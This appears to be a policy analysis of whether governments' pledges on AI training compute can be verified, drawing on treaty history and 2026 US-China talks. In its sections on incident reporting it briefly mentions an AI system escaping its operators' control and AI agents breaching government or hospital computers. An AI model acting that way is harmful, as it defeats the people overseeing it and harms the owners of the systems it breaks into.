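# Can states' pledges on AI training compute be verified and believed?

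## Compute pledges and what makes them believable

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train an AI model. During training, the developer passes large amounts of data through the model, measures its errors, and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to reduce those errors. The arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures how fast a chip works rather than how much work it has done.

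A compute pledge is a promise that one government makes to others about the computing used to train AI, or about the machines that do it. Interest in such promises comes from rivalry. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, warns that major powers increasingly treat the most capable AI as a national security priority, which raises the risk of an arms race. A government that restrains its own developers may lose its lead to a foreign programme, the objection Gan (2026) starts from in *Agreements Have a Clock*. A promise of mutual restraint or openness eases that fear only if each side has reason to believe the other.

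### Why promise about compute

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is easier to govern than the other inputs to AI development (data, algorithms and skilled people). They give four reasons: outsiders can detect compute, governments can deny people access to it, anyone with access can count it, and very few firms make the chips. A chip is in one place at a time, draws power and gives off heat, whereas a developer can copy an algorithm or a dataset and send it abroad in minutes.

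So few companies make advanced AI chips and their key components that monitors at a handful of factories could count new chips as they leave. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), ASML makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chips already sold are harder to track. The paper cites a count by the research organisation Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them.

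Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues concede that a cheap new technique could sharply raise a model's abilities, and that any fixed threshold needs revision as chips and algorithms improve. A state could therefore comply fully with a compute pledge while its developers built a model capable enough that a rival would want to know about it.

### How many chips, for how long

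The amount of compute in a training run follows from four quantities:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at 30 to 50% for large runs. Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparison, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 290 days.

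Power use can be calculated just as directly from the number of chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses in a modern data centre, giving about 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| H100 chips | Days to reach 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation | Days at 50% and at 30% | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 23 and 39 | 138 MW |
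| 10,000 | 290 | 231 and 386 | 14 MW |
| 1,000 | 2,890 (about 8 years) | 2,315 and 3,858 | 1.4 MW |

A state can hide a training run more easily at a smaller site, but the run will take longer. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, which they equate with roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A run kept below that size at a single site would take most of a year or longer. Faster chips would shorten the run, as would spreading it over several sites, so both make it easier to hide.

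The formula is also imprecise when utilisation is uncertain. If a rival knew that 100,000 H100s ran for 29 days, but knew the utilisation only to within Epoch AI's usual range, the total could be anywhere from 0.75 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, which could be above or below the threshold. Where it can, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design. For common language models, the count is six times the number of parameters, times the number of training examples, times the number of passes over the data. This method is more precise, but it requires facts about the model that developers tend to guard.

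A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required American companies to notify their own government of training runs above 10^26 operations. No publicly known model had reached that threshold at the time. Epoch AI, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), estimated that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first to exceed it, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those counts cover only notable, publicly announced models. A duty to declare runs of this size would still have meant dozens of declarations in its early years, which an inspectorate could plausibly handle.

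### Four kinds of pledge

Suppose two rival states, each home to leading AI developers, sign an agreement. Each promises to declare to the other every training run above 10^26 FLOP, to open the declared sites to inspection, and to report serious incidents, such as an AI system escaping its operators' control. Neither promises to limit how much compute it uses for training.

A state that pledges to report its training compute can break that pledge by omitting or falsifying figures, and the declaration itself may not reveal it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board therefore holds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. It describes a scheme in which developers notify an authority before a large run and, as a cross-check, the company supplying the compute confirms the notice before granting access.

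Admitting inspectors is different, because everyone can see if a state refuses to let them in. The weakness is that inspectors in the example have a right to enter only declared sites, so they would not visit a data centre that the state never declared.

Information-sharing pledges concern events more than quantities. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A state breaches such a pledge by not reporting an incident, so a state that receives no reports cannot tell whether there were no incidents or the other side concealed one.

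A limit forbids some training outright. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training. The stakes are higher under a limit than under a reporting pledge, because the honest party gives up capability and the cheat may gain a lead. Under the reporting pledge, the two states in the example may train a model with 10^27 FLOP as long as they declare it. Cheating would let them hide how far they have come, which has some value, but probably less than a forbidden head start. A reporting pledge can therefore rely on weaker checks than a limit.

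Published proposals for verification go much further than anything governments have agreed to. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, one of which lists up to a hundred policies. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) have since added *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint study by American, Chinese and other researchers. As of late November 2026, no agreement publicly known to be in force appears to oblige one state to report training compute to another. The US-China incident channel was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

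### Checking a promise and believing it

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues define verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying. A pledge's credibility is how much reason other states have to expect it to be kept. Verifiability usually makes a pledge more credible, but a pledge can have either quality without the other.

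Inspectors can establish what a state is doing while it remains in a treaty, but they cannot stop it from leaving. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) calls an unprecedented degree of control by an international body under a voluntary agreement. Yet the treaty lets a member withdraw if it discloses the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal, though Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate. For an agreement capping training compute, Finke recommends a notice period of four months, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Even with perfect verification, a rival would then have only four months' warning of a lawful withdrawal.

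In a more recent and opposite case, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November 2026 and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The pledge appeared in no written statement after the talks (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither side had explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Even if both leaders meant what they said, neither can look inside the other's command systems to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited degree today, and only to a limited degree after five years of serious effort.

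They are more hopeful about data centres. They judge that rules on the computations run there are not verifiable now but would be after the same five years of work. As a precedent, they cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which new ways of verifying missiles helped make possible. Whether a pledge can be verified depends partly on whether states start developing the methods early enough.

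### Five conditions

A rival has reason to believe a compute pledge to the extent that five conditions hold:

1. The promise is definite.
2. The rival would notice a breach in time.
3. The rival's response would make the breach unprofitable.
4. The promise survives domestic change.
5. The government controls those who own the compute.

All five are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for some weakness in another. For instance, a state with little to gain from cheating needs less monitoring.

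A definite promise lets both sides agree on what counts as a breach before either accuses the other of one. The 10^26 threshold is less definite than it looks, because a developer might stop at 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP, release the model, and later train it further. Whether that developer owes a declaration depends on whether the agreement adds the two stages together, and Epoch AI's database records later fine-tuning in a separate column from training compute. The Shenzhen pledge is much vaguer, because a human could be "involved" by weighing each strike or just by switching the system on at the start of the day.

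Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call for warning that is very likely to come before the violator has gained a meaningful advantage. The worked figures show that this standard is hard to meet. Inspectors who visit every three months could miss a 29-day run entirely and find the chips doing legitimate work, unless the machines keep records that nobody can alter. Gan studies a pause in AI development during which both countries keep adding chips. He focuses on the response window, the time between the start of a breach and the moment when a response comes too late. In his illustrative calibration, the window shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to under 6 after two years. These figures rest on assumed inputs and concern a pause, which is a stricter promise than the one in the example. The same mechanism applies to the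 example, though, because doubling the number of chips halves the length of a secret run.

Detecting a breach is of little use if nothing follows. In Gan's model, detection deters because the wronged country would restart its own development and recover its position. This threat is credible because the country would be better off carrying it out than doing nothing. Finke is more pessimistic, assuming that great powers without technical means of halting each other's AI face only minor material consequences for a violation and comply mainly to protect their reputations. Concern for reputation may be enough to uphold a reporting pledge, but it seems a weak deterrent for a government that expects a secret training run to give it a decisive lead.

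Domestic political change can undo a promise that both sides made in good faith, as when the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 under a new president. Finke expects governments to change their views on AI faster than their views in other fields. American politicians' views on AI differed widely in November 2026. VOA reports that Trump said at the summit in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while within days a Democratic member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, was calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If Washington offered a ten-year pledge, a foreign government would have to guess which of these views would prevail.

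The condition about control has no close parallel in missile treaties, where the state that signs also owns the weapons. Sastry and colleagues found that most AI compute is in private hands. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China, and most other developers rent from such firms. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that developers can get around some kinds of hardware control by renting data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions. Koopmanschap and Barten read the Epoch AI count as showing that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. A government in the running example could therefore break its promise unintentionally if a company under its jurisdiction trained a model above the line on chips rented abroad and told no one. If its rival found the undeclared run, the rival would have no easy way to tell whether the cause was negligence or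 deceit.

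## Reporting and information-sharing pledges without inspection

Suppose the two states in the running example keep their promises to declare large training runs and report serious incidents, but drop the inspections. Each then depends on what the other chooses to tell it and what it can find out for itself.

A rival can check the figures in a false declaration against each other, but it has no figures to check if a state omits a run entirely. Suppose a state declares a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s over 60 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The declared total implies utilisation of about 23%, below the usual 30 to 50%, so the rival has grounds to ask questions.

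The same problem affects incident reports. Let p be the chance that a serious incident happened in a given year, and r the chance that the state would report it. If no report arrives, and the state never reports incidents that did not happen, the chance that one happened anyway is:

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

A rival might start by putting the chance that a state had an incident in a given year at 50%. If the state reports nine incidents in ten, a year without a report lowers that estimate to 9%. If it reports only two in ten, the estimate falls only to 44%, so the rival learns very little from the silence. The rival doesn't know what share of incidents the state reports, because that share reflects the honesty it is trying to judge.

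### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, is the best-known arms treaty without inspections. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, had a veto.

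The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that the government created in the early 1970s. The programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but without inspections it had no good way to prove that it had stopped.

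In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Because this was a false report rather than an omission, outsiders could in principle refute it, but doing so took 13 years and a change of regime. In 1992, Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Researchers led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the meat story plausible, were then able to visit the city. They mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. The wider biological weapons programme had stayed hidden for longer than the leak. Western governments had suspicions but learned its scale only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

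Members agreed in 1986 to exchange yearly reports, known as confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. The Soviet Union took part while still running its secret programme. Russia did not use one of these reports to admit to an offensive programme until 1992, and it dated the programme from 1946 to March of that year.

In the late 2010s, roughly 80 of more than 180 members, or about 45%, filed a report in a typical year. The share did not pass half until the 2020s. Many of the states that do not report have little biotechnology and few officials to fill in the forms, so they are probably not hiding anything. But with so many reports missing, a state does not stand out by failing to file. A small UN office circulates the reports without checking them, and nothing happens to a state that sends none. By contrast, if just two states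 exchanged annual reports, both would notice when one was missing.

Members tried to add verification. In 1992 and 1993, government experts examined 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to taking samples inside laboratories, and concluded that some of them would strengthen the convention. Negotiators then held 24 sessions between 1995 and 2001 on a protocol that would have created an international organisation to visit declared facilities and investigate suspicious ones. Inspectors in the running example lack the power to investigate suspicious facilities, as they may enter only declared sites. In July 2001, the United States rejected both the 210-page draft and the approach behind it, and the negotiations collapsed. The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not improve compliance and would harm American security and commercial interests.

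Part of the difficulty was specific to biology. The Biological Weapons Convention bans agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, and a vaccine factory may use the same equipment as a weapons factory. A compute pledge is easier to judge in this respect, because the number of operations in a training run doesn't depend on how the developer intends to use the model. The commercial objection applies more directly to AI, since developers have as much reason as drug companies to keep their secrets from foreign inspectors.

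### Nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks

Governments have been more willing to report when they expected others to find out anyway. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant had detected fallout and Swedish officials had begun asking where it came from. By then, secrecy was no longer hiding the accident and was damaging trust in the Soviet Union.

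Within five months, states had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and the Soviet Union signed it on the first day. It now has more than 130 parties. When an accident at a reactor or another listed facility may send dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border, the state responsible must promptly notify the countries at risk, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident. Each party also names a contact point that others can reach at any hour. The convention does not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but the five nuclear powers of the time said they would do so voluntarily.

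Releases can still go unreported despite the convention. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fission, but no government reported a release. European scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, with the Mayak reprocessing plant as the most likely source. Russia denied that any accident had happened there. The levels reaching Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that it had no duty to notify. A state can easily stay silent when it decides for itself whether an event is serious enough to report.

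Reporting an outbreak honestly also often harms the state that reports it. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries restricted its food exports, and lost trade and tourism cost it several hundred million dollars. Other governments learned that reporting an outbreak could damage their economies. The International Health Regulations then in force also covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report a new respiratory disease, later named SARS, when it appeared in southern China in November 2002. China did not report it until February 2003. In April, a military doctor, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that officials were still understating the number of cases in Beijing.

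States revised the regulations in 2005 with these failures in mind. A government must now report any event that meets at least two of four criteria:

- The event may have a serious effect on public health.
- It is unusual or unexpected.
- There is a significant risk that it will spread internationally.
- There is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade.

A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event and a further 24 to notify the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO may also ask a government to confirm or deny press reports and other unofficial information, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours. This partly makes up for the weakness of self-reporting, because the WHO can question a state that has reported nothing.

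Covid-19 tested the new rules. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked for details the next day, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January. Outside monitoring revealed the outbreak within days, but it could not make China share everything it knew. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, yet no sequence was public until a team in Shanghai released one on 11 January.

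States can still be penalised for reporting honestly. South Africa reported the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the United States and the European Union had restricted travel from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that it was being punished for good science. An AI developer's government would face a similar choice, since reporting an incident could expose a security weakness, reveal how capable a secret model was or invite demands for a halt.

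AI incidents also vary in how visible they are. An AI agent that breaks into foreign computers may leave traces for the victim to find. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. But if a model evades its operators' control inside a laboratory and they shut it down an hour later, no other country is likely to notice.

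### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that more than two years had then passed without official talks.

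Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume government talks on AI, but at first only China publicised this. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and rare earths and does not mention AI. Two days after that document's release, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but gave no date or agenda, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

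The September summit in Washington produced a written commitment from both sides. The substance of the American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is only three sentences long. The two countries established a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, set the next exchange for "by November 2026" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) also quotes the Chinese text, which matches the American one almost word for word, except that it places the next exchange "in" November and uses a different name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China's State Council continued to call it AI.

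The mismatch over the name does little harm in itself, but neither text defines an incident, which is a more serious gap. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would warrant using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A government could therefore stay silent about almost anything without clearly breaking its promise. Trump also did not present the talks as a step towards stricter rules. Before the summit, he wrote of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

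The accounts of the November meeting in Shenzhen differ much more. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who made the pledge on military AI public, first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", in remarks reported by The Straits Times. The second version would allow a machine to make smaller decisions alone. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. His reported statement does not specifically mention military decisions.

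A day after the talks, the United States had not published its own account of them, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In its readout, China promised greater cooperation on AI, and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) adds that the two sides will draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". The military pledge therefore rests mainly on a television interview with an American official, Bessent. His version may well reflect what the leaders said, but China could later deny that it accepted it. In May, the White House similarly claimed agreement on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons, but Chinese statements affirmed neither claim, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

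The incident channel does not appear to be working yet. Nine days before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Washington and Beijing had agreed on a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents, and that he expected them to share their methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports both plans. VOA noted that he did not say whether the channel was operational, and neither government appears to have announced its opening by late November. Trade officials moved faster, with the Board of Trade, which the two leaders also agreed to create in May, holding its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

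No published commitment from May, September or November obliges either government to disclose training compute, list its data centres or accept monitoring. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing comes closest, but it concerns methods, and a government could explain how it tests models without revealing which models it has. The two governments did clash over compute around the time of the Shenzhen meeting. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

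### For and against unchecked reporting

An incident channel can be useful even between governments that distrust each other, because the sender often has its own reason to be truthful. If an AI agent under test in one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other and shut them down, the first government would want to explain that this was an accident before the second took it for an attack and retaliated. A warning might also help the second government contain the damage. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on incidents like this, which cause serious physical or economic harm.

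Such a call is easier if officials already know whom to contact and have done so before. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before a crisis. The notification rules for nuclear accidents and outbreaks rely on standing contact points for the same reason. Preparing would also force each government to improve its own information. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for notifying each other. He also suggested a dedicated technical staff.

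Reports can also become useful later, when someone gains the means to check them. North Korea declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Samples taken by inspectors pointed to several operations over a number of years. Without the declaration, the samples would still have shown past activity, but they would not have revealed a specific false statement. Yearly compute declarations could serve the same purpose. If a state declared a million H100-equivalents in 2027 and inspectors found far more in 2030, it would have to show when it acquired the rest.

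Unchecked reporting can make a rival feel safer than it is. The Soviet Union filed its yearly reports under the biological weapons treaty as a cooperative member would, but filing them was not reliable evidence that it was complying. The danger is greatest if governments treat regular reports as a substitute for intelligence work, or if legislators see a hotline and conclude that stronger checks are unnecessary. An honest state may also put itself at a disadvantage by revealing its accidents and weaknesses to a rival that reveals nothing in return.

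A hotline could even help a state to deceive. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. The victim may be unable to tell the two apart for days, and a government that had ordered an attack could use the hotline to call it an accident. The victim would then have to weigh that official explanation against its own evidence, which would arrive more slowly.

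These risks seem tolerable for incident reporting. A false hotline message is dangerous, but so is having no quick way to explain a real accident, and each side can still investigate what it is told. The case for declarations of training runs is weaker. A government rarely gains by telling a rival how large its newest model is, and a training run harms nobody abroad who might expose it. The pressures that made states report nuclear accidents are therefore mostly absent, so an unchecked declaration deserves little trust.

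## What counts as training compute

Inspectors can check a declaration of training compute only if both states agree on what it should include. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to test nuclear weapons underground at yields above 150 kilotons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites that treaty as a precedent for compute thresholds, because a number leaves less room for dispute than a description. But the two governments disagreed about how to measure yields. American analysts estimated them from seismic waves, using a formula suited to the rock under the US test site in Nevada. Waves weaken less in the rock under the main Soviet site, so the formula overestimated Soviet yields, and for much of the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.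 The two governments did not agree on a fuller measurement protocol until 1990.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP could cause the same kind of dispute. The two states in the running example would have to agree on which operations count and how to add them up.

### Which operations to include

Developers build a language model in stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller sets of chosen examples. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to favour the attempts that succeed. These later stages are called post-training.

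A pledge covering only pre-training would be simple, but developers could get around it by moving work into later stages of training. Scher and colleagues therefore define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings.

Reinforcement learning is still awkward to count, because the chips spend much of their time producing attempts. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter to write one token (a word or fragment of a word), and training on that token takes roughly six. If a developer keeps one attempt in four, the model writes four tokens for every one it learns from. Writing those four takes eight operations per parameter, and learning from the one takes six more. A developer who counted only the learning would report about 43% of the total.

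Synthetic data, meaning training material that another model has written, raises a similar question. So does distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 10^12 parameters took 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and it writes 10^13 tokens for a student with 10^11 parameters. There are at least three defensible figures for the student:

| What the developer counts | Student's training compute (FLOP) |
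|---|---|
| The student's own training | 6 × 10^24 |
| That, plus the teacher's writing | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Both, plus the teacher's training | 2.1 × 10^26 |

Only the last figure is above the threshold. Counting the teacher model's training is also the hardest approach to defend as a general rule, since the training of a teacher with fifty students would be counted fifty times. Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's text, but not to train the teacher, seems a reasonable compromise, provided the declaration identifies the teacher.

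How much compute a training run counts as also depends on numerical precision. Chips can store each number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would therefore finish 10^26 8-bit operations in about two weeks, half the time given earlier for 16-bit arithmetic. If the pledge converted everything to 16-bit equivalents in proportion to the number of bits, that run would count as only 5 × 10^25 operations and would not have to be declared. Scher and colleagues avoid this by taking the higher of the raw count and the 16-bit equivalent.

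### Split runs and successive runs

A company might train one model at three sites, performing 4 × 10^25 FLOP at each. No site reaches the threshold, but the whole run totals 1.2 × 10^26. A pledge that applies to models instead of sites would catch this, as long as somebody has all three figures. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats a run spread across firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from finding a hidden cluster. If two firms in two countries each did half the work, each government might honestly report that it had nothing to declare. One answer is to require declarations from both the state where the developer is based and any party whose territory holds the chips. The declarations could also be checked against each other.

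Further training of an existing model is harder to handle. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, mainly to stop developers from substantially upgrading existing models. They don't explain how to add up successive runs, either in their definitions or in their article on training. Ten rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP would each stay within the limit but total 9 × 10^23. Under their scheme, inspectors must approve each round and could refuse, but a reporting pledge has no such safeguard.

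The states in the example could instead keep a running total of compute for each model, including the compute used to train any earlier model it was built from. They would need to exempt small additions, or a student who spent an afternoon fine-tuning a downloaded model would have to declare it if the original had taken 10^26 FLOP. In its 2025 guidelines for AI companies, the European Commission set a comparable threshold at a third of the original model's compute. A running total also depends on good records, and a developer can log discarded attempts and synthetic data far more easily during training than it can reconstruct them for an inspector a year later.

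### Thresholds in published drafts

Koopmanschap and Barten found thresholds in four of the eight proposals they compared. The four are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre, all from 2025.

| Proposal | Prohibited training run | Licence or monitoring | Rules on the size of a cluster |
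|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | Advance report, approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP | Above 16 H100-equivalents, only in declared and monitored facilities |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Above 10^25 FLOP | No threshold given | No threshold given |
| Miotti and colleagues | Above 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
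| Aguirre | Above 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

The states in the example only have to declare the 10^26 FLOP run. Two of the proposals would forbid it, and the other two would require a licence. Scher and colleagues propose the strictest rules. Above 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors access to its data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Their ban would start below the compute used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They justify this by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that a low limit leaves a margin for better algorithms.

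The caps on speed have a separate purpose. They slow a forbidden run, which gives other states more time to notice and respond. If Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s refers to peak speed, the largest legal cluster would need about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Under the limit Miotti and colleagues propose, it would need about eight years.

### Why a fixed number loses its meaning

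Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) studied more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halved about every 8 months, shrinking by a factor of roughly 3 each year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a yearly factor of 5.3 to 1.8.

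A later estimate is higher and much less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 standard tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of one generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. But the factor was 4 using one Llama generation and 20 using another, and the full range ran from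 1 (no progress) to 50.

Suppose a worrying capability, such as breaking into foreign computer networks, needs a training run of 10^26 FLOP today. The table shows how quickly that requirement would shrink and how long 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take to meet it.

| Years from now | FLOP needed at 3× a year | Days on 1,000 H100s | FLOP needed at 6× a year | Days on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
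| 0 | 10^26 | 2,890 | 10^26 | 2,890 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 965 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 482 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 322 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 80 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 107 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 |

After two years at the slower rate, a developer could train the model in under a year at a site drawing 1.4 MW, well below the size that satellites reliably detect. The developer also wouldn't have to declare the run, because it would be nearly ten times smaller than the threshold.

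The table makes progress look smoother than it is. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which almost all current language models use. It also found much smaller gains in small training runs than in large ones. A compute threshold might therefore remain a useful guide to a model's capability for several years, then lose most of that usefulness within a single year.

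Other estimates of the rate vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses 3.2× a year, based on the falling price of running openly available models, with a 90% interval of 1.5× to 6.8×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2× to 6×, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates as high as 60×. A planner could reasonably start from 3×, but should not build a treaty that fails if the true rate is twice that.

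### Distant sites and longer thinking

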